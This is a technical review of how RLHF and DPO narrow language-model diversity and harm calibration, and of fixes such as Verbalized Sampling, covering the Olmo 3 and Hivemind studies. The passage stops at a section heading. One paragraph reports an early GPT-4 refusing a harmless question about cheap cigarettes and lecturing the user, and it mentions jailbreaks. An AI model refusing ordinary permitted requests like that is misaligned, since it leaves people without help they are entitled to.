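# Recovering from the side effects of RLHF without abandoning it: the evidence

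## What RLHF changes in a language model, and what would count as recovery

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a scoring function to those comparisons, and then adjust the model until its answers score well. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT and Anthropic used it for Claude, and some form of preference training has since become standard for chat models.

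After RLHF, a language model tends to give the same few answers where many would be equally good, and its confidence tracks its accuracy less closely. It also learns to refuse harmful requests, but people find ways around the refusals. Researchers have proposed fixes for each of these problems that keep preference training in place. Judging those fixes requires some idea of what the training did to the model.

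### From base model to aligned model

A language model starts as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π_base(y|x) to every possible answer y. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in ordinary text. All later training is called post-training, and it produces the aligned model.

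Post-training with RLHF usually has three stages. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran all three on the task of summarising Reddit posts, which makes the stages easy to see. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, here the summaries attached to roughly 120,000 posts. Next they trained a reward model. This is a copy of the base model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x,y) for a prompt and an answer. It learned from about 64,000 human comparisons, on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

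P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In the last stage the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. The quantity it tries to maximise is

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x)).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty. The divergence is zero when the new model π gives exactly the same probabilities as the base model, and it grows as the two move apart. The weight β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the optimal model would put all probability on the highest-scoring answer, and because the reward model only approximates human judgment, optimising hard against it leads to strange or incoherent text. Developers often measure the divergence from the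 SFT model instead, as Kirk and colleagues did. The mathematics is the same, so "base" in the formulas below can stand for either model.

This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives in the following form:

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call the right-hand side π*, the objective can be written as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses β for the inverse of this weight, so a larger β in its formulas means a weaker penalty.

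If the base model assigns answers A and B a probability of 50% each, and the reward model scores A 0.2 higher than B, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.2/β).

| β | Factor on the odds | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | e² ≈ 7.4 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | e⁴ ≈ 54.6 | 98% | 2% |

Under the preference formula above, a gap of 0.2 means that people choose A over B only about 55% of the time. Training therefore turns a near-even split among annotators into a model that almost always gives one answer, even when the optimisation works perfectly.

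Two features of the solution affect whether the lost answers can come back. First, two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the base model, so the narrowing comes from differences in reward, including differences unrelated to quality. One proposed source of such differences is typicality bias, annotators' preference for familiar-sounding text. Second, any answer with nonzero probability in the base model keeps a nonzero probability. At β = 0.05, answer B still appears about once in fifty-five samples.

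Actual training runs may not reach the optimum, though. Kirk and colleagues tried raising the KL penalty, which according to the formula should keep more of the original variety. Performance fell, as expected, but so did the diversity of answers to a given prompt, and they did not explain why. Dierking and colleagues used two-option questions, which let them compute the RLHF objective exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They did find the expected effect, with weaker penalties doing more damage to a model's ability to take the opposite side. They were measuring something different from the variety of summaries, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but it would be unwise to rely on β to control diversity.

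### DPO as a second route to the same place

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning. The trick is to read the closed-form solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

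The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another, and the preference formula only ever uses differences. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of the two models. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B:

loss = −log σ( β · log(π(A|x)/π_base(A|x)) − β · log(π(B|x)/π_base(B|x)) ).

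In the worked example at β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × log 7.4, or 0.2, the same as the reward gap. The aligned model's probabilities now replace the reward model.

DPO and RLHF therefore share an optimum, so the arithmetic in the table also applies to DPO. DPO can even be worse in one respect. If a pair appears only once in the data, with A marked as the winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap between A and B widens, even if annotators were split 55 to 45, because the single label doesn't record that split.

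### The three faults

The early evidence for narrowed answers comes from the same summarisation experiments. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from a model for each of 500 posts and measured how much the 16 differed. One measure turns each summary into a vector that represents its meaning, and takes one minus the average similarity between the vectors. For the largest model in one series, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, this score fell from 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.06 after RLHF. A measure based on distinct word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.07. Both drops are for repeated answers to one prompt. When the researchers compared single summaries of many different posts, the same model scored 0.73 on the meaning measure after either kind of training.

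On general instruction following, the team found no meaningful difference in diversity, which they attributed to using measures designed for short texts. They also compared RLHF only with supervised fine-tuning, not with the base model, so their results leave out any diversity already lost in the supervised stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through every stage of post-training and found that the stage at which diversity is lost depends on the training data. In the models that learned from written-out reasoning, most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. "RLHF narrows models" is therefore imprecise, and a fix that changes only the preference stage may address the smaller part of the problem.

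The usual reference on confidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them, and checked how often the options in each group were correct. The base model was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct. For example, options with a probability of about 70% were right about 70% of the time. Calibration was much worse after post-training. In a separate comparison on school and professional exams, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on multiple-choice questions on average, so post-training apparently made the model's probabilities less reliable without reducing its knowledge.

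The closed-form solution suggests how that could happen. Suppose the base model gives an answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time in such cases. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 in favour of that answer raises its probability to about 94%, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time. This is an illustration, and nobody has shown that it happened in GPT-4. The plots cover one model and all of its post-training together, so they cannot show whether RLHF in particular caused the damage. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, says only that RLHF models may lose the calibration of their pretrained versions, with probabilities skewed towards the more likely answers. Later work measures the damage, mostly with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

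Refusals are a different kind of fault because the base model never had them. The same GPT-4 report described models after RLHF as still brittle on unsafe requests and sometimes too cautious on safe ones. When asked where to buy cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 refused and lectured the user. To correct both errors, OpenAI added a training reward from GPT-4 classifiers that followed a written rubric. The model earned this reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The resulting model responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) still worked, and OpenAI recommended monitoring the model in use as a complement to training it.

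The GPT-4 figures are three years old and are a poor guide to the refusal rates of current models, but the trade-off between two kinds of error remains. One is vulnerability to a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests. The other is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would be immune to jailbreaks but useless. The base model offers a standard to return to for narrowed answers and poor calibration, but there is no earlier state to recover for refusals, so "recovery" can only mean that the protection holds without making the model less useful.

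### How much variety is there to recover?

A base model's variety includes a good deal of rubbish. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, start from the observation that random tokens are as diverse as text can be, and they count only the diversity that remains once bad answers are out. They call this effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form it is

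(number of different valid answers) / (number of answers generated).

Most of their tests used computer programs, because these can be checked automatically, without subjective judgment. They turned 108 competition problems into open-ended tasks that specify an input format but let the model decide what the program does, and they generated 32 programs per task. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the tests, however different the code looked. The team also collected stories for 100 creative writing prompts and had a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) judge the quality of each story and the similarity between pairs. They tested models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families at each stage of post-training.

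By this measure, preference-tuned models scored higher than both the base models and the supervised ones. The researchers report differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. Preference-tuned models led supervised models by 0.77 for programs and 1.54 for stories. But when the calculation for stories used the same judge's similarity ratings and gave no weight to quality, preference-tuned models fell behind supervised ones by 2.39.

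This result seriously challenges the premise that RLHF leaves a model with less to offer, but it has weak points. For programs, the advantage came from the models trained with reinforcement learning (2.49 over supervised models), while models trained with DPO alone showed no statistically significant gain. Running without an error is also a low bar for quality. For stories, the judge was itself a commercial chat model, which may well favour the polished style that preference training produces. That would inflate the quality scores of preference-trained models.

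But Shypula and colleagues also found that, among valid programs only, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than supervised models did. They scored higher overall because many more of their programs ran. In a hypothetical case, a supervised model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run and all 8 do different things, so it scores 8/32, or 25%. A preference-tuned model also writes 32, of which 24 run, but these do only 12 different things, so it scores 12/32, or 37.5%. Half of the second model's working programs are duplicates, and it would score 75% if all 24 did different things.

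How much diversity RLHF removes depends on how diversity is measured. Raw diversity falls a lot, though one can recover most of it by making the model worse, for instance by sampling so randomly that it makes errors. Effective diversity may not fall at all relative to the base model. The aligned model is still less diverse than it could be if it kept its quality and stopped repeating itself, and a sensible fix would target that shortfall. Its size varies with the task. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among the right ones, and found that narrowing made up most of the loss on a test of instruction following but well under half on a set of programming problems. A claim to have restored some percentage of a base model's diversity therefore means little unless quality is also measured.

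### Repair, workaround and containment

Fixes for these faults can be repairs, workarounds or containment. A repair changes the model so that it behaves better under ordinary prompts, including on tasks the repair did not train it on. A workaround draws out the better behaviour only when someone uses a special prompt or procedure. Containment leaves the model unchanged and limits its inputs or outputs, for example by filtering out dangerous answers before they reach the user.

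Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model's default, which is what it does when the prompt specifies no perspective, from its steerability, which is whether it can take up another perspective on request. The line between repair and workaround follows this distinction. A model can have a narrow default and remain fully steerable, in which case a workaround can succeed. If training has damaged steerability as well, even a clever prompt may not produce other perspectives, and only a change to the model will help.

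Repair isn't always the best choice. A novelist who wants ten different plots may be happy with a prompt that produces them, and a developer worried about weapons instructions may care much more about whether a filter holds than about what the model would have written without it. The distinction between the terms matters mainly because a paper can report a real improvement without establishing which of the three it has achieved. Five checks help determine which.

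- Does the default change? The test is an ordinary prompt with no special instructions, since that is how most people use a model.
- Does the gain carry over to held-out tasks? A model can learn to vary its answers on one kind of question, or to state its confidence well on one benchmark, and behave as before everywhere else.
- Does the model keep the benefits of alignment? Undoing post-training altogether would bring back the base model's variety and calibration, along with its unhelpfulness. In the experiments of Kirk and colleagues, RLHF models beat supervised ones on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, so even a retreat to supervised training has a price.
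- Does the fix still need the base model? Some methods consult it during training and others every time the aligned model answers. Many companies do not release their base models, which puts such methods out of reach for anyone outside the company.
- What does it cost? The bill may come as extra training, as several generated answers where one would have done, as slower responses, or as harmless requests that the system now turns away.

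## Verbalized Sampling: asking for several answers with probabilities

The simplest proposed fix for narrowed answers changes only the prompt. Instead of one joke about coffee, the user requests five, with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten chat models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and reported 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting in creative writing. The paper has since appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, with the same main figure. The method came from a theory that attributes much of aligned models' repetition to the people who compare answers during training.

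### Why annotators might narrow a model

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators bring these habits to their work and favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. They call this typicality bias. A base model gives conventional text a high probability, so they used that probability as a measure of typicality and split the reward into two parts:

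r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + a · log π_base(y|x).

Here r_true is the true quality of the answer and a is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + a/β.

Equally good answers share the same exponential factor, so among them, training raises each base probability to the power γ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Any positive bias makes γ larger than 1, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely answers.

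Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At γ = 4, which requires a bias three times as large as β, these become 87%, 11% and 2%. Two separate requests for a joke would then produce the same joke 76% of the time, up from 38%. This will happen even if the reward model and the optimiser both work perfectly, because the bias is already in the data.

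The team tested for this bias with HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, the answer that a base model gave a higher log-probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of a was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, each one-standard-deviation increase in the typicality gap between two answers raised the odds that raters preferred the more typical one by 42% to 47%.

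This is decent evidence that raters lean towards typical text, but weaker evidence of how strongly training narrows a model. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a model probably assigns clear writing a higher probability, so part of the estimated bias may be a preference for real quality. The units also differ, because the team fitted a to the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of n tokens, the fitted value implies γ = 1 + a/(nβ). With a 20-token joke, a = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is about 1.3, and the three jokes have probabilities of roughly 55%, 28% and 17%. With β = 0.01, γ is about 3.9, close to the example above. The same measured bias could therefore produce mild narrowing or severe collapse, depending on the training settings and the length of the answers.

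Typicality bias cannot be the whole cause either. Zhang and colleagues used published checkpoints of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, to measure how diverse its continuations of poems were at each stage of post-training. They used the same measure as Kirk and colleagues, one minus the average similarity in meaning, given here as a percentage. With an ordinary prompt, diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss happened before any training on preference data. Karouzos and colleagues found something similar in some of the Olmo 3 models.

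### The prompt, and why it might work

The method only adds a short instruction before the user's request ("Write a short story about a bear"). The instruction tells the model to sample five possible responses at random from the full distribution and to give each a numeric probability. Another version restricts the responses to those with a probability below 0.10. The model writes the probabilities as ordinary text, so the method works through any chat interface, without access to the probabilities the network actually computes.

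Zhang and colleagues also tested two extensions. In one, the model reasons step by step before it writes the five responses. In the other, the user asks for five more responses at each turn of the conversation.

The argument for the method is clearest for a model that has collapsed completely and always gives the same response to a given prompt. A request for a joke about coffee always produces the same joke, the base model's most likely one. A request for five jokes always produces the same list. Training has still pushed the model towards its most typical response, but the most typical list contains five different jokes, so picking from it at random gives each a 20% chance. A request for jokes with probabilities produces a list with weights, and picking according to those weights could reproduce the base model's original proportions, which were 50%, 30% and 20% in the example above.

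*Verbalized Sampling* formalizes this argument. If the list includes every possible answer with the correct probability, sampling by those probabilities reproduces the base distribution exactly. If each stated probability is off by at most ε, so is each resulting probability. A plain list has no such guarantee, because picking from it at random always gives each entry an equal chance.

The proof shows that a response of this kind could exist, but only experiments can show whether a trained model will write one. There are reasons to doubt that it will. Nobody can list every joke about coffee, and the model may well give probabilities that are unrelated to what its base model would have done.

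### Results on creative writing and factual questions

The main experiments used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. Every method produced 30 responses per prompt. Ordinary prompting made 30 separate requests, while the list methods made six requests for five responses each. The comparison included a plain list, which asked for five jokes, for example, without mentioning probabilities. The scores below, from *Verbalized Sampling*, are averages across models and use the same diversity measure as the Tulu experiment.

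| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Plain list of five | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |
| Five with probabilities, after reasoning | 25.8% | 38.2% | 62.9% |

Average quality was slightly lower with the standard method than with ordinary prompting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the responses against fixed rubrics, and scores fell from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems, from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and from 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes. The plain list had nearly the same losses. Some models lost more, such as GPT-4.1, whose poems dropped from 68.6 to 63.7. Reasoning first raised the average for poems to 64.7, above ordinary prompting. The judge was also one of the models under test, which is not ideal, though it graded all the prompting methods the same way.

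People noticed the extra variety too. For each kind of writing, 30 annotators rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The study was small, with one strong model used for each kind of writing and pairs covering ten topics.

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Plain list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| With probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

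Questions with many correct answers allow a cleaner test, because nobody has to judge similarity or style. The researchers used 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers. For each question, they collected 100 answers per method, either one at a time in separate requests or in lists of 20. On average, separate requests covered 10% of the correct answers, plain lists covered 64%, and lists with probabilities covered 67%. Nearly all the answers were correct, with a precision of 1.00 for separate requests and 0.96 for both kinds of list.

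The method did not reduce accuracy on questions with a single right answer. The team used 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and scored the answer the model rated most probable, or its first answer if it gave no probabilities. Accuracy was 31.0% with ordinary prompting, 31.3% when the model was asked for a plain list of answers and 32.9% when it was asked for probabilities too. These differences are small next to those between models, so it is safest to conclude that accuracy stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method does not weaken the models' safety behaviour.

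### How much of the gain comes from the list

Most of the measured improvement comes from asking for a list, even without probabilities. In the embedding scores, a plain list accounts for about two thirds of the total gain over ordinary prompting for poems, 60% for stories and nearly 90% for jokes. It accounts for about 95% of the gain on questions with many correct answers. The reported figure of 1.6 to 2.1 times compares the diversity of Verbalized Sampling with that of separate requests. Verbalized Sampling is about 1.2 times as diverse as a plain list for poems and stories, and 1.06 times as diverse for jokes.

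A list helps because the model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, and repeating an answer would be unusual in a list. This benefit has little to do with asking for probabilities. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) explains that repeated samples cluster because the model generates each one independently, so nothing discourages it from repeating an idea. A list helps even without mode collapse. In the three-joke example, two independent draws from the base model would match 38% of the time, while a list of two different jokes has no repeats.

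Whether asking for probabilities improves on a plain list depends on the model. With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the plain list produced slightly more diverse poems than the list with probabilities (26.8% against 26.0%). With GPT-4.1, the plain list scored 10.6%, the same as separate requests, while the list with probabilities scored 15.2%. The benefit of adding probabilities was larger in human ratings than in embedding scores. For stories, annotators saw almost no difference between a plain list and separate requests, so nearly all the improvement came from adding the probabilities, whereas for jokes nearly all of it came from using a list.

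Another experiment measured usefulness instead of similarity. The team had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths questions with each prompting method, trained small models on the questions and worked solutions, and tested those models on three maths benchmarks. Average accuracy was 32.8% without this training. Training on questions from separate requests lowered it to 30.6%, presumably because the questions were too alike. Questions from plain lists raised it to 34.3%, and questions from lists with probabilities raised it to 36.1%. Asking for a list again accounts for about two thirds of the gain over separate requests, but asking for probabilities still adds 1.8 percentage points.

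The probabilities also let a user adjust how diverse the responses are, which a plain list doesn't allow. The user can request only responses with a probability below 0.1, or below 0.01, and in tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds produced more diverse poems, stories and jokes. This works without changing sampling settings, which many chat interfaces don't expose.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by another group, found less benefit from asking for probabilities. The paper studied how to collect as many good, distinct answers as possible to one question. It scored each set by adding up the quality scores of the distinct answers and dividing by the highest total a set of that size could reach. The standard prompt, which asks a model for as many valid answers as it can give, produced more diverse sets than asking for one or two answers at a time.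 Verbalized Sampling did about as well as the standard prompt, or slightly worse.

The two papers' findings may differ because of how many responses they requested at a time. Zhang and colleagues mostly requested five, so a model could repeat itself from one request to the next, and asking for probabilities may have reduced that repetition. If the model puts everything into one long list, there is less of this repetition to reduce. Someone who wants many short answers can probably skip the probabilities. For longer creative pieces, where a model writes only a handful at a time, they seem worth including.

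Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of model matters a lot. They compared 18 open models on 1,000 open-ended prompts, with 50 answers to each. The best single model reached 23.8% of the maximum score, while choosing the best model for each prompt with hindsight would have reached 33.0%. A router trained to predict the best model from the prompt alone reached 26.3%. Rewording the request will not produce good answers that a particular model is unlikely to write.

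### Does the base distribution come back?

Zhang and colleagues say that Verbalized Sampling not only increases diversity but recovers the diversity of the base model, and they support this with the Tulu experiment. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling scored about 30% on the poem task, compared with 10.8% for ordinary prompting and 45.4% for the base model. By this measure, it kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, while ordinary prompting kept less than a quarter.

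The figure is hard to interpret as recovery, though. Incoherent poems may inflate the base model's score. The score for Verbalized Sampling includes the benefit of writing the poems in groups of five, which would raise diversity even if the model had never collapsed. Two sets of poems can also be equally varied but have nothing in common, so a score of 30% does not show that the aligned model writes the poems the base model would have written, or writes them in the same proportions. It does show that the aligned model can still write fairly different poems on request, which matters in itself.

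A more direct test uses the names of US states. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet give a probability for each state, averaged the results over ten trials, and compared them with how often the states appear in RedPajama, a large public collection of web text. The two distributions were close, with a KL divergence of 0.12. This is a very easy case because there are only 50 possible answers, the model can list them all, and it was trained on a great deal of text about which states are large or famous. A model could produce sensible numbers from that general knowledge without access to the probabilities its base model would have assigned. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for Claude's training data, which Anthropic has not published. It is unknown whether the agreement would hold for jokes or stories, since there is no table of frequencies to compare them with.

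The answers lead to a different conclusion from the stated probabilities. In the test with 100 answers per question, ordinary prompting led Claude 4 Sonnet to name California 95 times and only one other state. With Verbalized Sampling, California appeared 5 times and the answers covered 20 states. Since the model gave 20 answers per request, the 100 answers came from five lists. If no list repeated a state, all five must have contained the same 20 states. That would be a large improvement on naming California 95 times, but the other 30 states never appeared, and the model seems to have repeated a typical list instead of a typical state.

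One version of the paper measures how far these answers are from an even spread over all the correct ones, and another measures how far they are from the frequencies in RedPajama. Verbalized Sampling came closer than ordinary prompting to both targets. But the two targets differ, since people write about California far more often than about Wyoming, so the method cannot be restoring both. Ordinary prompting was so concentrated on a few answers that almost any spreading out would bring it closer to either target.

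One experiment uses the stated probabilities. It simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to a charity, and compared the donations with those from 200 real conversations. At each turn, the model playing the potential donor wrote several candidate replies, and a selection rule picked one. The mismatch between simulated and real donations, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (0 for identical distributions), was 0.390 with ordinary prompting and 0.287 with a plain list. Picking replies according to their stated probabilities lowered it to 0.246, but picking at random from the candidates lowered it further, to 0.198. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model chose how many candidates to write in the random version but had to write five in the other. Still, if the stated probabilities carried good information about how people behave, using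 them should have helped more than ignoring them.

The experiments support the claim that much of the model's variety survives post-training and that a prompt can elicit it. They don't establish recovery, because how closely that variety resembles the base distribution is mostly untested. The probabilities the model attaches to its answers are better treated as part of the prompt's wording than as measurements.

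### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Although a prompt can bring out this much variety, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that training still has to change. They reported that language models repeat themselves and also resemble one another, a pattern they called the Artificial Hivemind. In their best-known example, they gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times each. The responses, they wrote, formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens that is supposed to increase diversity, made little difference.

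Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They argue that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, may only mean that it does not increase diversity, and is little evidence about other methods that don't change the model. Jiang and colleagues had also offered no evidence that changing the training would work better. Schaeffer and colleagues then tested prompting and found that it reliably raised the measured diversity of responses.

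They also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses and weavers in 13.6%. Many rarer comparisons also appeared, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles. In a set of responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Since models already produce other ideas occasionally under an ordinary prompt, a better prompt could make those ideas more common.

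In the newer data, however, Schaeffer and colleagues report that the model gave several metaphors instead of the one requested in 132 of the 750 responses, and that most of the rare comparisons came from these. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. This fits well with the evidence on list prompting, which shows that models produce much more variety when they write several answers together, even when nobody requested that. When they give a single answer, they are about as repetitive as Jiang and colleagues feared.

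The re-evaluation also affects how to interpret diversity scores. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 even though they expressed different ideas. Such pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, which corresponds to a diversity of about 28% to 30% on the scale that Zhang and colleagues use. A score of 22% for poems therefore does not mean that the poems all had the same idea. Some convergence remained after this correction, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

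Neither paper compared the models with people. Human writers might also choose rivers when asked for a metaphor about time, and without that baseline it is hard to say how much of the models' sameness is a fault. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the Hivemind is unreal, but they argue persuasively that the published evidence does not show that training is the only remedy.

### A workaround with few requirements

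Verbalized Sampling is clearly a workaround by the five checks. The model's default does not change, so a user who types "Name a US state" still gets California. A company could add the instruction to every conversation without users seeing it, but its software would then have to choose which of the five responses to show. Always choosing the one with the highest stated probability could bring back much of the repetition.

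Because the method involves no training, the equivalent of a held-out test is whether the same instruction works on many kinds of request and with many models. It worked to some degree on every task above that called for variety, but strong models benefited more. The gain in diversity was 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions. Small models also struggle more with the format. The diversity of GPT-4.1-mini's poems rose from 8.4% to 14.8%, but their quality fell from 61.1 to 56.5. All of these models are at least a year old, and the trend with size suggests current ones might benefit more, though nobody in these studies has tested that.

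The method keeps the main benefits of alignment because it doesn't change the model, which follows the instruction using the skills it gained in post-training. It also doesn't need the base model, which is its biggest practical advantage over the alternatives. Anyone with a chat window can use it, even with models whose developers don't publish the weights or token probabilities.

Thirty story ideas take about as much text with Verbalized Sampling as without it. But a user who wants only one story has to wait for the model to write five and pay for the four they discard, which becomes expensive for long texts and awkward in a live conversation. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, can add further variety. The prompt can also be combined with changes to the model itself, such as restoring some of its layers from the base model.

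## Whether the lost variety is still in the weights: Olmo 3 and layer restoration

A workaround such as Verbalized Sampling can succeed only if post-training made the lost variety rare instead of removing it. The difference is a matter of degree, because even an optimally trained model keeps some chance of giving each of the base model's answers. An answer that falls from one sample in ten to one in a hundred is still easy to find, but one that falls to one in a million is too rare to find in practice.

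### Where the Olmo 3 models lose diversity

The developers of Olmo 3 released checkpoints from every stage of post-training for three lines of models that share one base model. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers per prompt with the same sampling settings for every model and removed any written-out reasoning before measuring the answers.

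The Think line reasons before answering, which it learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct line answers directly and learned from a broader mix of sources. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how much each stage changed semantic diversity (the meaning-based measure from the earlier experiments), as a percentage of the base model's score.

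| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct had the same kinds of training in the same order but lost their diversity at different points, so the training method alone cannot explain when the loss happens. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data, particularly the narrow range of examples from only two teacher models. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct line started from the Think line after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. At that point 38% of the diversity was left, and Instruct's own supervised stage raised that to 62%. The two lines also ended with almost the same diversity, which suggests that the data affects when diversity disappears more than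 how much disappears.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but missed most of the benefits of post-training. It solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge model preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's only about half the time.

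The lost variety is in meaning rather than wording. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Comparing only the phrasing would therefore make the aligned model seem more inventive.

### Taking the reasoning away

Reasoning before answering might itself push a model towards one answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they answered immediately. They report that diversity did not return, and conclude that the collapse is in the weights and that changes at inference time, when the model is answering rather than training, cannot fix it alone.

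Most of their results fit the narrower claim that the format isn't to blame. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, diversity went from 0.091 to 0.102, against 0.408 for the base model. On the school maths problems it hardly moved. But their own figures show large increases on summaries:

| Summaries of | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
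| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

The more varied summaries were also worse. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share of summaries that a judge preferred to a reference summary dropped from 98% to 50%, about the same as for the base model. For Reddit posts, it dropped from 38% to 12.5%, well below the base model's 26%. Much of the regained diversity therefore probably consists of bad summaries, but it came back without any change to the weights.

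The Olmo 3 study's general conclusion about inference time is too strong. It rests on one intervention, switching off the reasoning, which takes the models outside the conditions they trained in. The study did not test prompts that ask for several different answers, and in the Tulu experiment a prompt of that kind nearly tripled the diversity of poems after DPO. The Olmo 3 result shows only that switching off the reasoning is not a useful remedy.

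### Putting layers back

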